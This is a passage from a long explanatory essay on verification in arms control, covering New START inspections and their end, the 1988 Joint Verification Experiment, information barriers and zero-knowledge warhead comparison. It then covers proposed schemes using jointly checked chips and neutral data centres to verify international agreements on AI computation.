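Suppose Russia reports that missile 417 has moved from a base to a repair depot. If American inspectors arrive at the base the next week and find missile 417 there, the notification was false. If they find a missile whose number is not on the list, they have evidence of an undeclared missile without counting all the others. Without the numbers, a host could show the same missile at two bases and conceal another. However, the host applied the numbers using its own technology, so it could have put the same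 number on two missiles without being caught, as long as inspectors never saw both at about the same time.

Edward Warner, who represented the American defence secretary in the negotiations, expected the inspections to help verify compliance and deter cheating. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, he told senators that each side would know the other had a significant ability to find differences between the reports and reality. Inspecting ten missiles a year covered only a small sample of several hundred, so inspections would be better at deterring a programme of cheating than at deterring the addition of a single warhead.

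### Disputes without a judge

When inspectors found something they could not explain, they could ask for a photograph. Once both sides had agreed on the angle, an escort stood a measuring stick beside the object and photographed it with the host's camera. The team leader and an escort signed the prints and attached them to the report. Either side could also record a complaint about the other's behaviour, and the other could answer it in the same document.

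Unresolved disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body made up of American and Russian delegations. It had no neutral chairman and could not outvote either government. It worked well on practical problems that both sides wanted to solve. Its *Agreement Number 1* (2012), for example, covers how each side would demonstrate to the other the equipment needed to play its recordings of missile flights.

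Russia's main complaint was harder to resolve. The United States had converted some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and it stopped counting them. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were irreversible. Its inspectors could look inside a converted tube, but the two governments disagreed about what a conversion had to achieve. There was no judge to interpret the treaty, so the commission could only keep discussing the dispute until one side gave way.

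The disagreement did not stop the inspections. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an official American tally, shows that by October of the treaty's second year the Americans had carried out 14 of their 18 inspections for the year and the Russians 12. The total usually given for the whole treaty is 328, about what one would expect if both sides used nearly their full quotas until early 2020, since nine years at 36 inspections a year would come to 324. Both countries also met the treaty's weapons limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

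### How the inspections ended

In March 2020 the two governments suspended inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, expecting the pause to be temporary. On 3 February 2021, with inspections still suspended, they agreed to extend the treaty for five years. They continued to exchange data and notifications, so each side received the other's account of its forces but could no longer check it at the bases.

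Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, when the United States wanted to resume inspections, Russia announced that it was temporarily closing its sites to American inspectors. It argued that Western sanctions, closed airspace and visa restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States, which gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The American government denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from coming. The commission was supposed to resolve such disputes, but Russia postponed a session planned for November in Cairo. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to admit inspectors and refusing to meet.

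On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty let either side withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons. By then no inspector had visited either country's bases for almost three years, although Fox News dates the end of inspections to Putin's decision.

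The American government responded in steps. In March it stopped sending Russia its half-yearly data, and in June it stopped notifying Russia about the movement and status of its missiles. It also withheld data from missile test flights, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft to enter the country. It called these measures lawful countermeasures and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. They did not persuade Russia to comply. Russia had already given up its access to American bases, and it could still learn a good deal about American forces from budget documents and debates in Congress.

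In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not include inspections, and Donald Trump did not accept it. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated", and Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate.

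### What came after New START

American and Russian negotiators discussed the treaty's expiry in Abu Dhabi that week. According to the Kremlin, they agreed that new talks should begin as soon as possible. The two countries also agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

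On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their declaration contained no deadline, no format for the dialogue and no commitment to a treaty (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). New START and its inspections therefore still had no replacement.

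China's refusal to join is one obstacle to a successor to New START. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but it argues that it still has far fewer than the United States or Russia. Inspection would also put China at a greater disadvantage. In a three-way treaty, each country would admit inspectors from two rivals, and the country with the smallest arsenal would reveal its weakness to both. The American ambassador suspected in 1962 that Khrushchev feared inspection for a similar reason.

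For now, the United States and Russia can monitor each other's arsenals only by national technical means, such as satellites. These can show silos, submarines in port and bombers in the open, but not the number of warheads under a missile's shroud. Each country has roughly 4,000 warheads and deploys fewer than half of them, so it could add warheads to existing missiles without building anything visible to satellites. New START barred both sides from interfering with national technical means or hiding weapons from them, but those bans ended when the treaty expired.

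### Would a neutral agency have lasted longer?

The end of New START shows a weakness in reciprocal inspection. Each government let inspectors in partly because refusing would mean losing the right to inspect the other. That incentive works only while both governments want access more than secrecy. Once Russia no longer did, no other body had the right to continue the inspections, and the United States responded by closing its own sites to Russian inspectors.

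Defenders of mutual inspection can reply that a host can expel a neutral agency too. North Korea ordered IAEA inspectors out in December 2002, tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and ordered the inspectors out again in April 2009, after they had returned. The agency could not force its way back in, and neither could the Americans in Russia.

But North Korea's decision did not end inspections in South Korea or Japan, whose obligations to the IAEA did not depend on North Korea's. The agency also kept its records and reported North Korea's conduct to the UN Security Council. An agreement between two rivals would gain less from a neutral agency. If Russia had expelled one in 2022, the United States would probably not have let it keep inspecting American bases for long.

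A neutral agency would have removed some of Russia's arguments for stopping the inspections. The agency's inspectors would not have needed Russian aircraft to reach the United States, and Putin could not have objected that they worked for a government that was arming Ukraine, though he might have accused them of passing secrets to Washington. Russia announced that it had stopped the inspections, so other countries did not need an agency to tell them. They would have needed one far more if Russia had kept its bases open and denied an American report of an extra warhead.

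## Instruments that both rivals can trust, from 1988

New START's inspectors could use a neutron counter to check that an object was not a warhead, but the treaty gave them no way to confirm that an object was one. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need that confirmation. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) warns that without it, a state could dismantle "hoax objects" and keep its real weapons in a secret reserve. Inspectors may not look inside a warhead, so they need an instrument to measure it, and each side has to worry about who built the instrument and who has handled it since.

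### Authentication and certification

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of assurance. In authentication, the inspecting state satisfies itself that an instrument works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the instrument is safe to use near nuclear weapons and does not store or transmit secrets.

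The host's certification and the inspecting state's checks conflict because each requires access that could undo the other. The host has to open an instrument to certify it, perhaps with no inspector in the room, and could then change how it works. If the inspecting state takes the instrument back to check it, it could add a hidden recorder, so the host would have to certify it again. After a measurement, the host also has a reason never to return the instrument, since its memory may contain secrets.

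New START's rules on inspection equipment mostly favoured the host. The inspecting state had to send its equipment, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host then had eight hours to examine it, with inspectors present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. The inspectors mainly checked that the detector responded to a known radioactive source. This was probably good enough for a device that only counted neutrons.

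A more complex instrument offers more ways to cheat. Vavrek and colleagues wrote a program that duplicates a random 10% of the gamma rays a detector records, but only while the computer's clock shows the time of the inspection. The host could then remove 10% of the radioactive material from a warhead, and the reading would look normal. After ten such inspections, the host would have enough material for another warhead. They hid the program in a public software library that the inspectors' code relied on, so comparing that code with a clean copy would not have revealed it.

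As a countermeasure, the inspectors run the instrument through a secret sequence of random settings before the host receives it, and repeat the sequence when it comes back. Radioactive decay is random, so the two readings will differ slightly even if nobody has altered the instrument. If an energy channel records p counts the first time and q the second, the inspectors calculate (p − q)² / (p + q) and average the result over all 1,024 channels. The average should be close to 1. A channel that went from 1,000 counts to 1,100 would score 100² / 2,100, or 4.8.

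The method detected both kinds of tampering the researchers tried. But the inspectors must get the instrument back before the host can undo any tampering, and the host may refuse to return an instrument it has just used on a real warhead. Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication an open problem in arms control.

### One explosion in each country

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took their own instruments to each other's nuclear test sites to measure one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. This Joint Verification Experiment was supposed to settle a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified the treaty, though both said they were complying.

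The treaty's negotiators had expected each side to measure the other's tests mainly with seismographs. Seismologists convert the strength of an explosion's seismic waves into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known size. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965. The American government corrected its estimates of Soviet tests by only about half as much as the data suggested, and throughout the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

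President Reagan's government wanted to use a system called CORRTEX instead. The measuring team lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the team calculates the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the rock. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, the government called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

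The Soviet side trusted seismographs more. They do not require foreigners to drill beside a bomb, and they can detect secret tests, which CORRTEX cannot do because somebody has to install its cable beforehand. Detecting secret tests mattered to Moscow, which had stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if Washington joined it.

The American government claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, against a factor of 2 for seismographs. A factor of 2 means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But seismologists can measure several kinds of wave from the same explosion. Combining three independent measurements, each with an uncertainty factor of 2, reduces the factor to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union and test explosions of known size would have reduced the uncertainty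 further. With CORRTEX, however, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Shevardnadze, his Soviet counterpart, signed the agreement on the experiment in Moscow in May 1988. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, local people near Semipalatinsk saw a huge American military transport land, and one reportedly asked whether it was war. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Nevada test cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the instruments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The American team also brought home rock cores, which provided its first Soviet geological data.

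At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismographs measured 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American instrument had recorded an American violation, but Washington insisted that the test had been below the limit. The two measurements are consistent, because CORRTEX had an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons.

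The American government refused to release the yield of the Semipalatinsk test, although van der Vink and Paine say the Soviet side had agreed to release it. Outsiders could therefore judge the two methods only by the leaked Nevada figures. The experiment produced data both governments could use, but it gave other countries little reason to believe either of them.

A new protocol to the treaty allowed both methods. For tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, the inspecting state could use cables at the site and take seismic readings at agreed stations in the testing country. Its inspectors could measure the outside of the canister that held the bomb, but they could not open it. They could also watch the host lower the canister into the hole and monitor their own cables electronically. The US Senate unanimously approved ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty came into force on 11 December.

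The James Martin Center credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials who wanted to continue testing promoted CORRTEX because a long argument about it would delay a complete ban, and that measurement was never the real obstacle. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, described the same reasoning in 1988. The experiment probably helped both governments ratify a treaty they had already decided to ratify.

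### Measuring plutonium behind a barrier

Neither government needed to hide the size of an explosion from the other during the experiment, but the shape, mass and composition of the plutonium inside a warhead can reveal the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea, who headed the project's office at the IAEA, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the initiative was meant to let the two countries place plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while the material was still in a secret form.

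The project relied on an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software between the detector and the inspector. The detector takes a full measurement, but the inspector sees only whether the object passed. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, a summary from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, the instruments would check whether plutonium was present, which isotopes it contained, and how much there was.

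Two detectors can do this together. One detects the bursts of neutrons that plutonium-240 nuclei release when they split spontaneously. A computer can use these bursts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. The other detects gamma rays, which show what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240. In an invented example, 0.12 kg of plutonium-240 at a share of 6% means 2 kg of plutonium in all. If the agreed minimum is 1.5 kg, the display shows a pass for mass, and neither figure appears outside the barrier. The two sides have to choose a minimum that doesn't itself reveal anything.

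After the test, the inspectors would seal the container and monitor it until it reached a conversion plant, where they would check it again. They would not see the plant turn the plutonium into a form that was no longer secret, but they would measure what came out.

Passing all three checks would not prove that the plutonium had come from a warhead, since any large enough piece with the right isotopes would also pass. This was acceptable for the Trilateral Initiative, because plutonium under IAEA seal cannot go into a bomb, whatever its origin. It would be a serious gap in a treaty that counted dismantled warheads, because a host could submit spare plutonium and keep its warheads.

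The inspectors also had to be able to trust the display. They could test the detector with ordinary plutonium, which should pass, and an empty container, which should fail. But a dishonest host could build a device that behaved correctly in these tests and then passed everything on the day of the inspection. The VCDNP summary lists authentication among the problems the Initiative left unresolved.

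New governments in both countries then decided, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". The project left a model agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think could still be the basis for one between the IAEA and nuclear-armed states. Scientists kept working on the instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter article on what AI researchers can learn from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) argues that the main obstacles to verification have been political rather than technical. The end of the Trilateral Initiative supports this, although its engineers had not finished the technical work.

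### Britain and Norway play each other

The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar project in early 2007. Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The NPT limited what they could show each other, because it bars Britain from helping another country build nuclear weapons and Norway from seeking such help. They therefore needed an information barrier and managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits.

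Norway and Britain practised inspections by playing imaginary countries. At first, Norway played "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played "Luvania", which did not. Luvania's inspectors made an introductory visit in 2008 and monitored the dismantlement of a mock weapon in 2009. In 2010 the countries swapped roles, so each faced the other's problem. British specialists who had demanded access as inspectors now had to protect a secret facility.

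In the 2010 exercise, according to the UK government (2012), the inspectors wanted detailed information, access to the buildings, their own equipment on site and measurements to check the host's declaration. The host wanted to limit the information it gave and to supply and operate the equipment itself. It did supply and operate the equipment, but agreed that the inspectors could select units at random and examine some of them. The two sides also planned to design the information barrier's hardware and software together, so that neither would have to accept a finished device from the other.

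Britain and Norway's standard for inspection equipment combines authentication and certification. The UK government says both sides must approve the equipment as matching an agreed specification, unable to collect sensitive information and restricted to its agreed tasks. In the exercises, people were able to negotiate and follow procedures based on this standard. But Britain and Norway are allies, and nobody was hiding a real warhead, so the exercises could not test whether the procedures would stop a government determined to cheat.

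### Ten units and one choice

Random selection lets the inspecting state check equipment that the host supplies. The host delivers ten identical units. The inspecting state chooses one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. Those nine have never been near a warhead, so they contain no secrets and the host can let them go, but the unit used in the inspection stays behind. Researchers have since suggested a similar approach for AI chips.

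If the host altered all ten, the inspecting state can discover the fraud by taking apart any one of the nine. If the host altered only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 90% chance that they take it home to dismantle. Altering two is worse for the host, because at least one will always be among those dismantled.

Dismantling nine sophisticated instruments may be expensive. The table compares dismantling all nine with dismantling only three of them, again chosen at random, on the assumption that anyone who takes an altered instrument apart will find the alteration.

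| Units the host altered | Chance of undetected cheating if inspectors dismantle nine | Chance if they dismantle three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With three units dismantled, the host does best by altering two. There is a 20% chance that the inspectors use one of the altered units, and if they do, a two-in-three chance that the other is not among the three they open. The inspecting state therefore dismantles six fewer units while giving the host only a slightly better chance of cheating undetected.

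These figures hold only if the host cannot predict or influence which unit is chosen. The host must also be unable to alter the selected unit before the measurement, so inspectors have to keep it in sight or under a seal that the host cannot defeat. The inspecting state must not be able to damage a unit at home and then accuse the host of tampering. The two sides could prevent this by dismantling the units together.

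The weakest assumption is that dismantling a unit reveals the alteration. Suppose an expert has a 5% chance of finding it in each altered unit, independently of the others. Even if all ten units are altered, there is a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that nine examinations all miss it. If the alteration is in a part of a chip that nobody can examine, opening more units will not help.

This problem has led some engineers to build simpler instruments. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a digital information barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital processor or software, from about 500 ordinary components such as resistors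 and transistors. Inspectors could X-ray each one or cut it open. Only 15 of the components handle the raw signal from the detector, which might contain secrets. A row of lights displays a count.

The device makes authentication much easier, but someone could still substitute a part in the factory or during shipping. Kowitt and colleagues do not specify where the parts should come from, how many to destroy in testing or how often to repeat the checks. They also leave open how to authenticate the rest of the equipment, including the detector, cables, high-voltage supply and connection to the neutron source.

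### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

Even an information barrier that nobody has tampered with collects the secret and then has to hide it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting it, based on zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography. The inspectors start with a reference warhead that they believe is genuine, called a template or "golden copy", and test whether another warhead is identical to it.

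The host places the warhead between a neutron source and a set of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on what is in the way, so the raw counts would form a picture of the warhead. To hide that picture, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels it out.

If the agreed total for a single detector is 1,000 and the reference warhead lets about 300 neutrons through, the host preloads about 700. An identical warhead also brings the total to about 1,000, and the inspectors learn only that the two match. A hoax that lets 400 through brings it to 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 100 is about three times the normal variation and would be suspicious even from one detector.

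The preloaded counts must also vary randomly. If the host always preloaded exactly 700, only the measured count of 300 neutrons would vary, by about √300, or 17. After many repetitions, the inspectors could work out the secret from how much the totals varied.

A dishonest host might preload 600 for the hoax so that its total also came to 1,000. To stop this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the warhead under test. If the sets differ, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors choose the pairing that hides the hoax. The other pairing produces totals of 900 for the reference and 1,100 for the hoax. The host's chance of going undetected for ten rounds is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

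*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory test of the idea. The test used detectors containing tiny liquid droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors had no electronics, so there was no software for either side to alter. The experiment showed that the method could confirm two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

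Later experiments used other physical effects. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested a method that makes nuclei emit gamma rays at energies characteristic of each isotope. Another method relies on isotopes absorbing neutrons of particular energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam, and the inspectors see only the combined effect of the filter and the warhead. In simulations, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* found that the measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* then tested this method experimentally.

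Kowitt and colleagues combined the filter with their analogue barrier. They used plates of highly enriched uranium as the genuine object and depleted uranium as the hoax. Their device counted neutrons in only two agreed energy ranges, and the counts distinguished the two materials. They note that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have also developed a zero-knowledge method based on this research, so scientists in at least one rival country take the idea seriously.

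None of these experiments has produced a system ready for use in a treaty. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* requires a method to accept real warheads, reject hoaxes and reveal no secrets. It also notes that worries about leaks have prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reported in 2023 that researchers had still not fully worked out the best procedure.

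### Guarding the reference warhead

A zero-knowledge comparison proves only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, an identical fake will pass every test. The inspecting state therefore needs another way to establish that the reference is genuine.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* describes how inspectors might obtain a real warhead core to use as a reference for later tests. A joint team arrives unannounced at a missile base and picks a deployed weapon at random. The weapon is probably real, because a government that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. People from both sides then accompany the weapon to a dismantling facility and protect it with seals. Workers take it apart under controlled conditions, so that nobody can add or remove anything, and its hollow plutonium or uranium core becomes the reference.

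Much of this resembles a New START inspection, with a surprise visit, a random choice and inspectors who keep a weapon in sight. The host must let the rival's inspectors into a missile base before the cryptographic part can begin, because otherwise they have nothing to compare.

Inspectors also have to guard the warheads that pass the test. The British government calls this chain of custody, and it is meant to give confidence that the parts leaving the dismantling plant came from the warhead that entered it. If someone breaks a seal on the way to the plant, the inspectors can no longer be sure that the warhead that arrives is the one they tested.

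## Jointly checked chips and data centres, 2023 to 2025

A seal can show that nobody opened a warhead's container on the way to the dismantling plant. It offers little protection for an AI model, because a model is a file that someone can copy without leaving a trace, and the copy works as well as the original. A rival that obtained the weights of an advanced model would get the result of the whole training run without paying for it. The host therefore has good reason to keep inspectors away from its models and training data.

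The rule is also harder to check than a limit on missiles or warheads, because nobody can tell from looking at a chip what it has calculated. Harack and colleagues add that any suitable chip can do the same calculation. A host could move forbidden work to machines the inspectors were not watching.

Technical proposals for verifying AI agreements began to appear in 2023, when Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips save snapshots of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips on site. This would need a feature that chips do not yet have. In 2024 Akash Wasil and others surveyed further methods, including the use of electricity records to find hidden data centres. Harack and colleagues, who credit Shavit as their main inspiration, looked for a scheme that could start with existing chips.

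### Recording what the host's chips do

The scheme uses two data centres. The host trains and runs its models in the first, on its own territory. The second stands on neutral ground and is used mainly to check what happened in the first. Both are mutually verified data centres, meaning that the two rivals have checked the hardware and software and so accept the output.

The inspecting state first sends people to check the host's building and hardware against its declarations. It then uses seals, cameras and other sensors to detect tampering, and posts monitors at the doors to check what goes in and out, much as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Harack and colleagues think the host can accept most of this without risk, because a seal on a cabinet reveals nothing about the calculation inside it.

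The next task is to record the calculation so that the host cannot later falsify the record. One method uses confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips. The chip encrypts its work so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. It also signs a statement of which code it ran, using a secret key built into the hardware. The other method adds new, narrow-purpose devices to the network connecting the machines. Each device saves a copy of the traffic for the host and sends the inspecting state a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties the host to that data without revealing it.

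Chips that train a model together exchange so much data that recording all of it would be impractical. Harack and colleagues suggest recording only what enters and leaves a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work on the same task.

At this stage the inspecting state has a long list of strings and does not know what they stand for. But the host can no longer substitute different records undetected. If it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and later produced the records of a smaller run, those records would not match the strings.

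Under the scheme, hardware at the exit of the data centre can also encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each state, so that neither can open it alone. The host gets the inspecting state's key only after the checks are complete. Until then it cannot use a model it has paid for, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. However, the inspecting state could do harm by inventing a doubt and withholding its key. If the agreement collapsed at that point, the host would presumably have to train the model again. A government might accept this risk if its rival's models were encrypted in the same way.

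### The neutral data centre

The host sends its full records, still encrypted, to the neutral data centre. A computer there recalculates the strings and compares them with those the inspecting state already has. If they match, the records are genuine, and the computer runs the inspecting state's tests on them. Both governments receive the agreed answers, and the computer deletes the data.

The inspecting state also has secrets to protect. If the host knew exactly which tests its model would face, it could train the model to pass them. Confidential computing lets each side review the code that will run while keeping some of its own data hidden.

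This resembles the information barriers that engineers built for plutonium, but a computer can apply far more complicated tests than a neutron counter. The computer also works on the actual records of the calculation, so inspectors do not have to guess from the data centre's electricity bill alone what the chips were doing.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a great deal if the inspecting state may ask as many questions as it likes. Suppose it asks whether a run used more than half the permitted computation, then whether it used more than three quarters, halving the remaining range each time. With ten such questions, it could determine the size of the run to within about a thousandth of the limit. The two states therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

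Harack and colleagues want the two rivals to build, maintain and secure the neutral data centre together, under the control of a third country or an international institution. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both rivals' consent. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. The states could set up several such centres in different countries, so that no single country could extract concessions by threatening to close one.

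This brings a neutral party back into an arrangement that was meant to work without one. Its job is much smaller than the IAEA's, because it only hosts the site, where both states can watch it, and does not measure anything or reach a conclusion. Two rivals could probably agree on a host more easily than on an auditor, but they would still have to trust it not to give one of them secret access.

Harack and colleagues take no position on who should oversee the whole system, but they do say which parts of the technology the rivals should develop together or in public. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification, and an AI agreement could add prizes for outsiders who find flaws in published designs.

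### Assessors with one-bit answers

Software can easily check whether a run stayed under a numerical limit. It may be less reliable at checking whether a model is dangerous, because the tests for that are immature. Harack and colleagues therefore consider adding human assessors, either as a stopgap while the tests improve or as a last resort when the software reports an odd result.

An assessor would work inside the neutral data centre, see only the material the host had agreed to show, and report each judgment as a single yes or no. One low-tech way to send the answer would be to raise a flag that both governments could see from outside the building. The arrangement has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code under tight control.

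Inspectors cannot be made to forget what they see. Argentina and Brazil accept that ABACC's inspectors return to work at their own country's nuclear plants. An AI assessor might be banned for several years from working for any government or major AI company. In the extreme case, assessors would live and work at an isolated site for years. Harack and colleagues think such isolation would rarely be workable, but might suit a crisis in which the agreement would otherwise collapse.

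Assessors would also be of limited use with the largest files. A training dataset can run to petabytes, and an assessor examining it would depend on the same software tools as everyone else. Assessors could do more with a short document, such as the host's plan for using a model.

### What each side could still doubt

The inspecting state's main worry would be the chips. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and the known way to examine them all destroys the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking apart fifty of them does not show that the fifty-first is unaltered. Random selection, which works for simple inspection instruments, is therefore weaker here. Inspectors using it would still catch a host that had to alter thousands of chips to defeat the system, but not a host that needed to alter only one.

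Harack and colleagues respond that the inspecting state does not need to understand the AI chip if it can trust the devices around the chip, which can be much simpler. Factories can make these devices with older methods that leave parts large enough to examine, or the rivals can manufacture them together. However, parts made with older methods are slower, and one slow device in a fast network could slow the whole data centre.

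If the rivals cannot agree on one device, each could install its own. Both devices would monitor the same traffic and produce the same strings, but only the host's would keep a copy of the data. Any difference between the strings would alert both governments to a problem but would not show whose device was at fault. Harack and colleagues mention a third device from an outside party, which could show which of the two was faulty. They present this as an idea for research and do not claim it would work.

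The host would worry most about theft. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state skilled in hacking, and the neutral centre would be an unusually attractive target because it would handle both rivals' secrets. Confidential computing does not yet solve the problem. The version on Nvidia's Hopper chips, for example, was not meant to stop a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the machine. Monitoring by both rivals would make such an attack harder to hide.

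The scheme alone cannot check the information that a model sends or receives over the internet while it runs. Harack and colleagues listed this as a limit because AI tools that rely on the internet were already common in 2025. The records also cover only the data centres that the host has declared.

Armed forces would object to any inspection that revealed where their computers were, as Khrushchev objected to inspectors who might locate his missiles. Harack and colleagues suggest building small military data centres inside shipping containers. Inspectors from both sides would check a container at a joint facility, after which the host could take it anywhere. Equipment inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened the container. The host would have to bring it back for repairs, and for another inspection if contact broke off for longer than an agreed time. Harack and colleagues call the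 idea highly speculative, and an inspecting state might still be able to work out the container's location from the reports.

### Today and in five years

Harack and colleagues estimate how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, both now and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
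| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training belongs in the fourth row, where the estimate changes most. The "yes" there depends heavily on the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly start at once, but that the main technical obstacles are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They call developing such centres, or discovering that they are infeasible, a major crux for AI verification. The five-year figure is therefore better read as a judgment about what a determined effort could achieve than as a schedule.

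However, their estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions. They assume that training can easily be split among many sites, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computation needed, and that an agreement may have to cover even secret military uses. Verification would be easier if any of these assumptions were wrong.

### Six layers that share some foundations

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors must look for undeclared computing and confirm that the host produced its declared models as it claims and that those models have the required properties.

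Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. The last column of the table covers the work that each layer would leave to the rival's own people.

| Layer | What it provides | Work left for the rival's people |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of the chip's own activity | Check the design and manufacture of the chip |
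| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, for comparison with declared work | Vet the taps, check the cabling, help guard the computers that analyse the data |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, for comparison with declared work | Vet and install the sensors, help guard the computers that repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from the host's staff | Provide a safe way to receive reports |
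| Interviews | Answers that may contradict each other or the records | Question the host's staff |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | None that needs the host's consent |

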